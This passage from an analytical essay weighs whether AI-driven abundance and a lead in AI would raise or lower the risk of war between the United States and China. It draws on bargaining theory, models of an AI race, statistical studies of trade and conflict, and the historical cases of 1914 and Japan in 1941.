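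Powell's model doesn't fully support either side. A state is dissatisfied when it could expect more from fighting than it has now, which can happen at any ratio of strength if the division of benefits doesn't match the division of power. Rapid shifts in power make war hard to avoid. In Organski's theory the attacker is usually the rising challenger, which wants a better position, while in Powell's it is usually the declining state, which fears a worse one.

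Power transition theory and Powell's account have different implications for AI because the United States is both the dominant power and the leader in the technology. If American AI pulled further ahead, China would move away from parity, which is reassuring under power transition theory. Under Powell's account, the same development is dangerous while it is happening, because China would be the declining state. If China took the lead instead, there would be reason for worry under both theories.

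Situational Awareness, the 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the fullest case for preponderance. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He believes superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive. Analysts disagree about whether a state could gain such an advantage over a nuclear power.

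He then compares a lead of two months with a lead of two years. With two months, neither side could risk stopping to fix a safety problem, and new weapons would keep upsetting deterrence. With two years, the leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted rules against its spread. He argues that they would take the deal because they would know they had lost.

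Aschenbrenner accepts that, before the lead is settled, the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous" and everyone behind would have a limited time to disable the leader's computing clusters. The settled lead he describes may well be peaceful, but the world has to get through this dangerous period to reach it. The deal also comes when the leader has the least need to honour it.

In the worked example with no growth and a war cost of 1, a declining state that expects to lose all its bargaining power will wait rather than go to war only if it trusts its rival's promise to give it at least a third of the benefits in every later period. After tenfold growth, with a war cost of 4, it needs at least 45%. With logarithmic utility, a much smaller share would be enough. Aschenbrenner does not say what share he means by "sharing the benefits".

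He rejects a treaty between equals because each side would gain too much by cheating. The arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, one secret project could overturn the balance of power.

### Would rivals race at all?

Several models address this earlier choice, whether two states would race to build advanced AI or hold back together. States cannot choose to attack in any of these models. War is included, if at all, as one of the harms of racing.

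*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will build AGI. That country gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance is *x*, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

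Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two levels of the shared cost.

| Own choice | Cost 10, rival at baseline | Cost 10, rival accelerates | Cost 30, rival at baseline | Cost 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
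| Baseline | 60 | 26 | 60 | 6 |
| Accelerate | 74 | 50 | 54 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, less than the gain of 24, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries accelerate and end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When the cost is 30, it is a coordination game in which each country holds back if it expects its rival to hold back, and accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate. This game has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad.

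In this model, a country never does better by holding back when its rival races, however large the cost. This is because the model assumes that once one country races, both bear the whole cost, so the second adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. If the second country's racing raised the cost from 30 to 60, it would get 0 by racing and 6 by holding back.

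In this model, the effect of abundance depends on how widely the gains spread, because the gap between first and second place drives the race. If AI made both prizes ten times as large and left the cost at 30, the gain from accelerating would be 240, and the coordination game would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. If growth instead mainly raised the prize for second place, from 20 to 80, the gain would fall to 6, and mutual restraint would be stable even at a cost of 10.

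In a second version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. With the numbers above, a cost of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, two countries that commit to a fixed pace will hold back only if doing so earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, holding back must earn at least 14 more. Belief that AGI is close therefore makes cooperation harder. The condition is hard to meet even when AGI looks distant, because companies that move faster usually have better products to sell.

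Other models reach a dilemma from different assumptions. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a pause that lets the rival gain directly lowers that payoff, and safety falls to the lowest workable level. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) does not assume this rivalry. Two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each. If they never develop safely, they expect 68 points each, reduced by their risk of losing everything, which is still the better result until that risk passes about 13%.

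*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. The paper accepts both assumptions and uses them to argue against racing.

If an AI project would really give one state a decisive military advantage and rivals understand this, they have reason to attack it before it is finished, perhaps with a limited strike that they hope will not bring nuclear retaliation. A project this large is unlikely to stay secret. Espionage would let some rivals keep up, but those who can't steal the technology would still have reason to attack. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of great powers would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed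 to outpace every rival would leave them little time to prevent that. If they kept control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their own country, even if the project was meant to defend democracy.

One analysis concludes that the race to build advanced AI is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even quite poor verification might be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

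The result depends mainly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If it were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. The payoff is low because the model treats states as purely defensive, and a government that wants only to survive has no use for a superintelligence that its rival is not building, especially a dangerous one. But a government that also wants the wealth, medicine or dominance it could bring may value it highly. The promise of abundance, which is supposed to calm the rivalry, then gives states a reason to build superintelligence even when nobody threatens them.

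*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause, with the choice depending on the danger. A win by a state that raced carries a 15% chance of catastrophe for both states, while a win by a state that paused carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The harm from a catastrophe is *C*, which can be larger than anything a state could win. The model also includes the size of any existing lead and the uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires.

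For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. In this model, a government that regards losing control of AI as only slightly worse than losing the race will keep racing, but it will pause even if its rival does not if it regards losing control as many times worse.

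The result depends on the assumption that pausing removes the danger completely and only slows a state somewhat. A state that pauses can still win, so the "pause" is closer to very careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but they expect it to grow because expert warnings, polls and new safety institutes suggest that governments and the public are taking loss of control more seriously.

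Their formulas also bear on the argument about parity. Racing rather than pausing is worth 0.15 on the scale that measures a lead. If one state leads by 0.1, the follower could overtake it by racing, and both race if *C* is below about 2.8, a wider range than at exact equality. If the lead is 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races unless *C* is above about 3.9. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, since only a large lead lets the leader be careful. But the follower in this model can only race or pause. If it could also attack, then like Powell's declining state it would have most reason to do so in the months when a lead of 0.1 was growing to 0.3.

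## Statistical studies of trade, wealth and war

In the bargaining models, growth prevents war only if fighting would put the gains at risk. Since the 1990s, political scientists and economists have looked for this effect in the record of past disputes. Most find that states that trade heavily with each other fight less. They disagree about how large the effect is, how much of the correlation exists because peace increases trade, and whether the effect holds for autocracies.

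### Pairs of states, year by year

These studies usually treat a pair of states in a single year as one observation, so France and Germany in 1910 and France and Germany in 1911 are separate observations. The outcome is whether the two states had a militarised dispute that year. The Correlates of War project maintains the standard list of disputes and grades them from threats, through displays and uses of force, to war, defined as at least 1,000 military deaths. A naval patrol sent as a warning can therefore count as a dispute, just as an invasion does.

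The main explanatory variable is usually the trade between two states divided by the output of each. Many researchers use the lower of the two ratios, reasoning that the less dependent state is freer to fight. They then control for distance, shared borders, relative power, alliances and democracy. Some include every pair of states in the world, while others keep only "politically relevant" pairs, which share a border or include a major power, because other pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, would be at peace however much they traded.

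In a typical model, the logarithm of the odds of a dispute is a sum of terms, one of which is a coefficient times the logarithm of trade. If that coefficient is −0.5, doubling trade multiplies the odds by 2<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.71. A 2% yearly risk of a dispute would then fall to about 1.4%.

### Does trade lower the risk?

The best-known positive result is from Oneal and Russett (1999). *The Kantian Peace* found that economic interdependence, democracy and shared membership of international organisations each made disputes less likely between 1885 and 1992, and not only during the Cold War.

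Barbieri's *Economic Interdependence* (1996) had found nearly the opposite. In her analysis, extensive trade ties made disputes more likely but had little influence on whether states went to war. Her data covered 14,341 pair-years between 1870 and 1938, with 270 disputes and 14 wars.

Part of this disagreement comes from how the two sides measured trade. Barbieri divided a state's trade with its partner by the state's total trade, while Oneal and Russett divided it by the state's output. The two measures are linked:

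trade with partner ÷ output = (trade with partner ÷ total trade) × (total trade ÷ output).

A closed economy that trades only 5% of its output but does 60% of that trade with one neighbour scores 60% on Barbieri's measure. That looks like heavy dependence, but losing the neighbour would disrupt trade worth only 3% of output. An open economy that trades as much as it produces, and does 5% of that trade with each of 20 partners, scores only 5%, but its trade with each partner is worth 5% of output. States with high trade shares also tend to be less open overall, so her measure may partly have identified closed economies.

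Missing controls may also partly explain Barbieri's result. Schneider's (2013) survey of the field attributes it to the lack of a control for power. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) point out in *Make Trade Not War?* that she also left out distance. Neighbours trade more and quarrel more than distant countries do, so trade can look like a cause of quarrels if distance isn't controlled for.

Whether researchers find a link between trade and peace also depends on which pairs of states they include. In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, Russett and Oneal (1999) applied their critics' methods to the years 1950 to 1992. They found no link across all pairs of states, but they did find one among politically relevant pairs. Restricting the analysis to those pairs is reasonable, since trade can't prevent a war that nobody had any reason to fight.

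Monica Lagazio and Tshilidzi Marwala trained a neural network, which can pick up interactions that a standard regression misses, to predict disputes from seven inputs: democracy, alliances, shared borders, distance, relative power, trade dependence and the presence of a major power. They then searched for changes to the inputs that would turn predicted disputes into predicted peace, and found that changing only trade dependence, or only relative power, was enough in every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a network trained on data in which trade goes with peace will predict peace when someone raises the trade figure, even if peace produced the trade.

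### Whether peace comes first

Firms avoid trading with countries that their own country might soon fight, so trade and peace could go together even if trade did not prevent conflict. Two teams tried to separate the effect of trade on disputes from the effect of disputes on trade by estimating an equation for each jointly. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) acknowledge in *Trade does promote peace* that both teams found that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict.

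Hegre and colleagues replied that the two teams had not dealt properly with size and distance. Trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence?* (Hegre 2009) had already examined how this makes it hard to separate trade dependence from size. Big states and close neighbours also have more disputes, which hides any calming effect of trade unless the model accounts for both size and distance. Once Hegre and colleagues did so, trade reduced conflict again, and conflict still reduced trade.

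Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny, one of the two teams, examined country size, proximity and measurement in their own paper that year. They still concluded that peace allows trade to flourish and not the reverse, according to *For better trade, give peace a chance* (2010). Since the two teams examined the same objections and reached opposite conclusions, the result probably depends on modelling choices that the data can't settle.

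The effect of conflict on trade is better established. Martin and colleagues estimate that a militarised dispute cuts trade between the two countries by more than 35% in the same year, and that trade takes about 17 years to return to normal. In some of their estimates, trade was already low three years before the dispute. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui calculate in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (2026) that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

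This effect is a problem for the statistics, but the argument for a commercial peace depends on it, because trade can deter a war only if the war would interrupt it. Levy and Barbieri (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, questioned whether states at war stop trading with each other. The 35% estimate suggests that most disputes leave much trade in place. But it covers many minor disputes, and economists who included the two world wars and counted only the most hostile disputes found a much larger drop.

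The most convincing recent attempt to isolate the effect of trade uses the spread of air freight. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Better aircraft lowered the cost of trade everywhere, but much more for some pairs than for others. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the paper's authors co-wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq, which are 14,000 km apart by sea but less than 3,000 km by air. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft changed little for them.

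No government chose this pattern to reward its friends, so good relations should not explain the extra trade it caused. Feng and colleagues found that trade made conflict less likely and less intense. Doubling the trade between two countries cut the probability of a militarised dispute by about 30% and made them less likely to regard each other as rivals. The opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, gave a similar result.

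This design deals with reverse causation better than the earlier ones did, but it is less good at separating the effects of trade from the other effects of better aircraft. Cheaper flights also brought tourists, students and officials, who may have improved relations even without trade. Military aircraft improved too, which would have made it easier to fight distant countries and could have hidden part of trade's benefit for peace.

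### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

The world became far more open to trade after 1970 without an obvious drop in the number of conflicts. Martin and colleagues explained this by arguing that trade between two states should lower their risk of war, while their trade with everyone else should raise it. Two neighbours that trade mainly with each other would both lose a great deal in a war. If each can buy the same goods from many other countries, they would lose less and have less reason to make concessions in a dispute.

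They tested this on disputes from 1950 to 2000 that involved at least a display of force, using trade figures from four years earlier to limit reverse causation. They then used the model to estimate what the risk in 2000 would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. The table gives the average yearly risk of a dispute for countries less than 1,000 km apart.

| Trade with each other | Trade with everyone else at 1970 level | Trade with everyone else at 2000 level |
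|---|---|---|
| At 1970 level | 3.67% | 4.81% |
| At 2000 level | 3.41% | 4.46% |

Globalisation thus raised the risk for nearby countries by about a fifth, from 3.67% to 4.46%, because the growth of trade with everyone else outweighed the growth of trade between neighbours. The effects were extremely small for countries more than 2,000 km apart, so the finding applies more to China and its neighbours than to China and the United States.

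The finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely is less secure than the finding that their trade with everyone else makes it more likely. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, only the effect of trade with everyone else remained. They attribute the other effect's disappearance to poor trade data for countries in conflict. Another possibility is that friendly countries trade more and fight less for reasons that rarely change, in which case the comparison across pairs was misleading.

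Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, repeated the analysis for 1976 to 2014. Neither effect was statistically significant with the four-year lag. Both appeared when trade and disputes were from the same year, which is what reverse causation would produce, at least for trade between the two countries. Ito also found errors in a variable that Martin and colleagues had used in a further test of causation, and could not get the test to work after correcting them.

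Ito's study was not an exact repeat, because it counted only disputes in which a state used force, while the original also counted displays of force. When Martin and colleagues had tried the narrower definition, the calming effect of trade between two states was no longer significant, but the harmful effect of trade with everyone else was significant. Ito also reports that a 1% rise in trade openness between two countries goes with a 61.5% fall in the probability of a dispute. This is probably a misreading of a coefficient of −0.615, which would mean a fall of about 0.6% for a 1% rise, or about 35% for a doubling.

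In his preferred model, which compares each pair of states with itself over time and controls for anything that affects one country in a given year, more trade went with fewer disputes. The link was clear between two democracies, weaker when only one state was a democracy, and absent between two authoritarian states. He argues that voters and firms can punish a democratic government for fighting a good customer. If he is right, trade restrains the United States more than China. But the CSIS account of the air-freight study lists China and Myanmar among the countries where trade reduced the risk of conflict most, which is hard to reconcile with trade promoting peace only between democracies.

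The estimates also differ greatly in size. The figures in the table imply that doubling the trade between two neighbours lowers their risk of a dispute by 5% or 6%. Ito's preferred model implies a reduction of about 8% for two democracies, measured against the average risk in his sample. Feng and colleagues' 30% is several times larger. The samples and definitions vary, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, a reader who accepts that trade promotes peace could think the effect either minor or very important.

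Zeng (2024), in *Microchips and sneakers*, gives another reason why the effect might vary between pairs of states. American trade with China was 3.6 times its 1980 level in 1990 and more than 100 times that level by 2010, yet the two countries became more hostile. Trade gives both sides more to lose from war, but it also enriches them, and some goods increase military power more than others. Zeng measured how well each state could turn its trade into military power, and found that the calming effect could vanish when the weaker state did this well and the gap in power was not extreme. This resembles Powell's argument that states turn down profitable deals when a rival could use the gains against them.

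### Wealth, markets and territory

Other scholars think trade is only a small part of the commercial peace. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke analysed disputes after 1950 and found that economic development, open capital markets and similar foreign policy interests predicted peace better than trade did. When he included these factors in the model, democracy no longer had a clear effect.

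Capital markets could help prevent war by making threats informative. Investors leave when a government starts a crisis, so a government that presses on despite the losses shows that it is serious. Its rival can then judge what settlement that government would accept. This addresses the problem of private information in Fearon's model, but it would do little about a commitment problem, since investors' reactions don't make a rising state's promises more reliable.

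Gartzke expected economic development to reduce fighting between neighbours over land, because most income in a rich economy comes from skills, finance and organisation, which an invader can't easily carry off. But he also expected rich states to have more disputes with distant countries, usually over policy, because they can afford ships and aircraft that reach across the world. His results fitted both predictions.

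Martin and colleagues, by contrast, found that income per person had no significant effect on the risk of a dispute. If income has opposite effects on disputes between neighbours and disputes between distant states, the two could partly cancel out in such an average, though that would not explain why their other results held up so well among neighbours. On Gartzke's account, abundance from AI might make conquest less attractive but distant intervention easier. A dispute over Taiwan could involve both effects, since Beijing claims the island as territory and Washington would be intervening from across an ocean.

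Michael Mousseau emphasizes how people earn their living. In a "contract-intensive" economy, most people depend on agreements with strangers, and they come to want a government that enforces contracts at home and respects law abroad. He measured this by life insurance per person, since a policy is a long-term promise from a company the buyer doesn't know. In his analysis of the years 1961 to 2001, states with such economies had no deadly disputes with one another. But most of these countries were also rich democracies allied with the United States, so the effect of their shared institutions is hard to separate from that of American protection.

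*How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* (Mousseau, Hegre and Oneal, 2003) examined deadly disputes from 1885 to 1992. It found that economically important trade reduced these disputes at every level of income, while the benefit of democracy depended on development. Poor countries could therefore become more peaceful through trade before they became rich, which modestly supports the view that abundance can spread peace widely.

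The claim that markets explain the democratic peace has less support. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* tests whether the economic variables in Gartzke's data could account for the link between democracy and peace. A variable could do so only if it were much more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. Only financial openness met this condition, and only for one decade and one measure of democracy. Open markets may still promote peace, but they probably do not replace democracy as the explanation for peace between democracies.

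### Equal and unequal power

The statistics mostly favour preponderance over parity in the old argument about which makes conflict less likely. Oneal and Russett found that disputes were less likely when one state was much stronger than the other. Martin and colleagues likewise found a lower risk when the gap in military spending was larger.

Ito appears to find the reverse, since a state was more likely to use force when its economy was larger than its opponent's. But he counted each state's actions separately, so the result is mostly about which state uses force, not how often unequal pairs fight. The result is also hard to interpret because his main model already accounts for each country's output in each year.

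These findings give some support to Aschenbrenner's view that a large, settled lead in AI could be peaceful, but they leave out two things that matter for his argument. First, a weak state that gives up an island without resisting is counted as peaceful, so peace between unequal powers may include a good deal of successful coercion. Second, the studies measure the balance of power in a given year, while Powell's declining state attacks because it expects the balance to shift against it. A pair of states could look safely unequal in the data just as the weaker one was deciding to attack before its position got worse.

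### How far the findings carry

War is so rare that most of these results are about lesser disputes. Barbieri's data include 14 wars in more than 14,000 pair-years. In Ito's data, which count each direction separately, only 90 of 267,344 observations were wars. Very few wars were between great powers, and those were mostly parts of the same two world wars, so they provide little independent evidence. Something that prevents naval standoffs may not prevent a war over a decisive strategic advantage, where the stakes are far higher.

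Trade also grew fastest in the decades after 1945, when nuclear weapons were making war between great powers much more dangerous. Oneal and Russett's data go back to 1885, so they include decades before nuclear weapons existed. Martin and colleagues' results held after controlling for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which were the first five nuclear powers. But neither test can show how trade would have affected the risk of war between the United States and the Soviet Union without nuclear weapons.

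American alliances raise a similar problem. Oneal, Russett and a colleague found in *Causes of Peace* that, after controlling for other influences, allies were no less likely than other states to have disputes and traded no more with each other. That would make alliances an unlikely explanation for the link. But an earlier CSIS analysis found that NATO membership raises trade between members by 12–27% in the long run. The averages in *Causes of Peace* cover every alliance since 1885, including many that were brief and between uneasy partners, so they could easily hide the effect of one unusually strong alliance.

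The largest gap is in the rate of growth. China, the most important fast-growing economy in these data, grew by about 10% a year for three decades. Economists who write about explosive growth from AI often mean 30% a year or more. Extending the estimates that far gives results that depend almost entirely on how one measures trade. If output and trade both grew a thousandfold, trade would double about ten times. The risk would fall by about 97% if each doubling of trade volume cut it by 30%, but it would stay the same if it depended on trade as a share of output, since that share would not change. Past data can't show which measure is right for such an economy, because volume and share have never diverged so much.

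### If states no longer need each other's goods

The second case assumes that trade would at least keep up with output, but it might not. Many countries import clothing, electronics and machinery because workers abroad are cheaper. If AI and robots did most of the work, cheap labor would matter less, and a country with enough energy and machines could make these goods at home. AI might also help find substitutes for imported minerals. However, automation cannot create copper deposits, and states might trade heavily in chips and AI services. It is not known which tendency would be stronger.

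*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) provides the closest evidence on a loss of trade between two rivals. It models the American and Chinese economies, with the two governments negotiating over a dispute. Each government privately knows how much it would lose from a war, and each has reason to understate this because the one that would lose more has to make the concession. If both understate their losses too much, the talks fail and war follows. Trade makes this less likely because it increases how much both would lose from a war.

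The model suggests that in the mid-1990s China was making concessions worth about 0.2% of American consumption to keep the peace. These concessions shrank as the United States came to depend more on Chinese goods, and had disappeared by 2015. American tariffs could win back some bargaining power, but they would also make war more likely by reducing the economic losses it would cause. In VoxTalks' *The Safety Paradox*, Mejean says that raising tariffs by 20 percentage points would increase the probability of war by 2%.

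In this model, replacing Chinese imports with goods made by American robots would work much like a tariff, but without the higher prices. The United States would have less to lose from a war, so it could demand more, and talks would fail more often. The model's structure implies that war is more likely when states have less to lose from it. The model estimates how much the risk would change if that is true, but it does not test whether trade prevents war.

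The 1970 and 2000 figures from Martin and colleagues suggest that it matters which imports AI replaces. In their table, the risk is highest, at 4.81%, when two neighbours trade little with each other and a lot with everyone else. A state that used AI to stop depending on its rival while still trading with its friends would be moving towards this situation. If AI reduced all trade, the risk would fall from 4.46% to 3.67%, because neither side could easily replace the other's remaining goods. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' estimate that doubling trade cuts the risk by 30% implies that halving it raises the risk by about 43%. Their headline result includes no separate reduction in risk from losing other suppliers.

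The change could also be one-sided if a leader in AI stopped needing imports while other countries still needed its AI. The leader would then have less to lose from a war, and the other countries would have more. Dale Copeland's work on trade and war suggests that a dependent state may fight too, because it expects its trade to be cut off, even while that trade is flourishing.

Some of the commercial peace could survive a fall in trade. Gartzke's mechanism depends on investors being able to move their money, not on trade in goods, so it would still work if people in each country owned shares in the other's AI companies and data centres. Governments that regard AI as a matter of national survival may not allow this.

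## Historical cases of trade, conquest and technological leads

Wars between great powers are too rare for statistics to explain much about them, but letters, minutes and memoirs record what leaders feared and hoped for. Historians can use these documents to show that a mechanism operated in a particular case, such as leaders attacking because they expected a rival to outgrow them, but not how often it operates. Suppose trade cut the yearly risk of war between two powers from 2% to 1%. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one war would fall from about 55% to about 33%. If war came anyway, a historian who studied only its outbreak might conclude that trade had not reduced the risk.

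The records are also better for wars than for crises that ended without war. A leader who drops a dispute to protect exports has little reason to say so, because a rival could exploit that weakness in the next one.

### Europe in 1914

A few years before the First World War, the journalist Norman Angell (1909) argued in *The Great Illusion* "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", though many people remember him for claiming that trade had made war impossible. He reasoned that modern wealth depends on credit and contracts. A conqueror who confiscates property therefore destroys the credit that gives it value, and the collapse spreads to his own economy. If he respects property instead, it stays with its owners and he gains nothing.

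Angell also pointed to bond prices. Belgium's 3% bonds sold at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors accepted a lower return from Belgium (about 3.1%) than from Germany (about 3.7%). He took this as a rough sign that a small state without military power could be as secure and prosperous as a great one, but Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914.

Angell claimed that fighting would be futile, and the First World War did not refute him. He thought peace depended on people accepting that claim, and too few had. Drexler's argument about abundance has the same weakness, since the prospect of riches restrains only leaders who believe in it.

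Trade between the future enemies was substantial, and Britain was Germany's largest export market. But trade was a smaller share of world output than it is now. Exports were about 12.5% of world output in 1913 and 22.5% in 2007, according to two economic historians' estimates published by the World Economic Forum (2016). Some who believe that trade promotes peace therefore argue that the trade ties of 1914 were too weak to prevent a major war.

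Economic ties may have helped keep the peace among Europe's great powers, which did not fight one another for more than four decades after 1871. Mulligan (2026), in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, attributes this partly to leaders' fear of financial catastrophe and of losing vital supplies and markets. Economic ties also gave governments new means of influence, such as loans, trade treaties and infrastructure projects, which Britain and France used well. Germany was vulnerable to financial shocks, and Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia could not protect their vital interests by economic means. Between autumn 1911 and spring 1914, all four turned to military build-ups, colonial wars or ultimatums, and other states responded with military measures. According to Mulligan, none of their leaders wanted a general war.

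Interdependence may keep the peace at first and later undermine it, because it benefits some powers much more than others. AI could have a similar effect if a few countries controlled the best chips and models, and a state with a strong army was weak in both.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, argue that interdependence did not fail in 1914. The war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were poorly integrated into the world economy. Crises among the less integrated eastern powers had regularly turned violent, while Britain, France and Germany had settled theirs without fighting. Germany and Russia then tightened their commitments to Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which gave control over war and peace to the states with the least trade to lose. This argument explains how a war could spread to major trading partners, but it explains less well why Germany supported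 Austria-Hungary so generously in July 1914.

Fear of Russia may have been one reason Germany went to war in 1914. Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due for completion in 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring its troops to the German border faster. In the spring of 1914, the chief of the German general staff urged the foreign minister to bring about a war before Germany's enemies became too strong. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera records that the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. These men were thinking like the declining state in Powell's model, even though Germany's economy was growing quickly.

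Keir Lieber's *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007) disputes this picture. Drawing on newly available evidence, it argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, and knew that it would probably be long and bloody. Ambition and fear are hard to tell apart in the documents, since a government that wants to dominate its neighbours will also worry about the one most able to stop it. German generals had also proposed preventive wars several times since 1871, and their governments had turned them down. The case therefore shows that fear of a rising rival was present when the war began, but not that such fear usually leads to war.

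### Japan in 1941 and the fear of losing trade

Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. The Americans had been tightening restrictions on other exports, including aviation fuel and scrap iron, since 1940. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon stopped the oil shipments. Japan had enough oil in storage for perhaps two years. Its leaders could give in to American demands, which included leaving China, or seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies while their navy still had fuel. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

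Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, put Japan's war with the United States at the centre of *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). His trade expectations theory holds that dependence on trade makes a state less likely to go to war if it expects the trade to last, and more likely if it expects to lose it. Japan had also depended on imports in the 1920s but did not fight the United States then. Copeland applies the same reasoning to Germany before 1914, whose leaders worried that other empires would shut it out of markets and raw materials.

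*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a critical discussion of the book, repeats the book's numerical example. A state produces 100 without trade and 110 with it. If it specialises and then loses the trade, it produces only 85, because it has stopped making the things it imports. To extend the example, suppose war would leave the state with the equivalent of 95. The expected value of peace is 85 plus 25 times the probability that trade lasts, so the state does better to fight if that probability is below 40%.

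The effect of abundance depends on how the state would fare without trade. If trade in AI raised its output to 200 and losing that trade still left it with 85, it would fight only if the chance of keeping the trade was below about 9%. If it relied on foreign AI so heavily that losing it would cut output to 40, the threshold would be about 34%. Large gains from trade therefore make a state less willing to fight, but heavy dependence makes it more willing to fight when it fears losing that trade.

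Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that a state that loses its trade can go back to making things for itself, so its output should eventually recover from 85 to 100 and the loss would matter only while it adjusts. This would have helped Japan little, because it had almost no oil of its own. A country that lost access to advanced chips could learn to make them, but this might take many years, and a delay of even a few years could be very damaging during an intelligence explosion.

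Shea also asks why Japan did not attack before the United States cut off its oil, if expectations were what mattered. The objection is fair, but Japan was still uncertain about the future after the embargo began. The embargo left it with a shrinking stock of fuel and little hope of a new supply on acceptable terms, so every month of waiting made a later war harder to fight.

Benjamin Fordham, another reviewer, objects that the less dependent state may use its advantage to demand concessions, which he argues is essentially how the United States treated Japan. War then depends on both sides' choices, not only on the weaker side's fears. He also thinks Copeland underrates domestic politics. Assassinations and other pressures had left Japan with leaders willing to fight a war many of them expected to lose, and different leaders might have backed down.

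Copeland studied 40 periods of crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and reported support for his theory in 86.7% of cases. Since every period ended in a crisis or war, the figure is weak evidence of how often dependent states stay at peace. Fordham points out that the sample leaves out the friendly relations between Britain and the United States after 1896, which trade may have helped to produce. Richard Maass, a third reviewer, notes that most of the conflicts were over regions that rival great powers each wanted, such as Manchuria, and not over trade between the rivals. Taiwan fits this description better than it fits Copeland's simple model of two trading partners, since both the United States and China need its chips.

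Monteiro and Debs complain that studies of this kind do not trace expectations about trade to objective features of the international system. One such feature may be the kind of goods traded. Mariya Grinberg's *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (2021) points out that some products take much longer than others to add to an enemy's military strength, so a government at war has less reason to stop selling them. Advanced chips probably add to military strength quickly. The threat of losing them might therefore deter war more than the threat of losing other goods of equal value, but they are also the goods a nervous government is most likely to restrict in peacetime. The United States began restricting sales of its most advanced chips to China in 2022.

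### What a conqueror can take

Liberman (1996) concluded in *Does Conquest Pay?* that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and make industrial societies work for them. This contradicted Angell, who thought a conqueror had to choose between respecting property and destroying its value. Liberman studied the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War and of Western Europe in the Second, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He thought modern economies were easier to exploit in some ways, because city workers who lose their jobs cannot feed themselves and because the technology that helps people organise also helps the police watch them.

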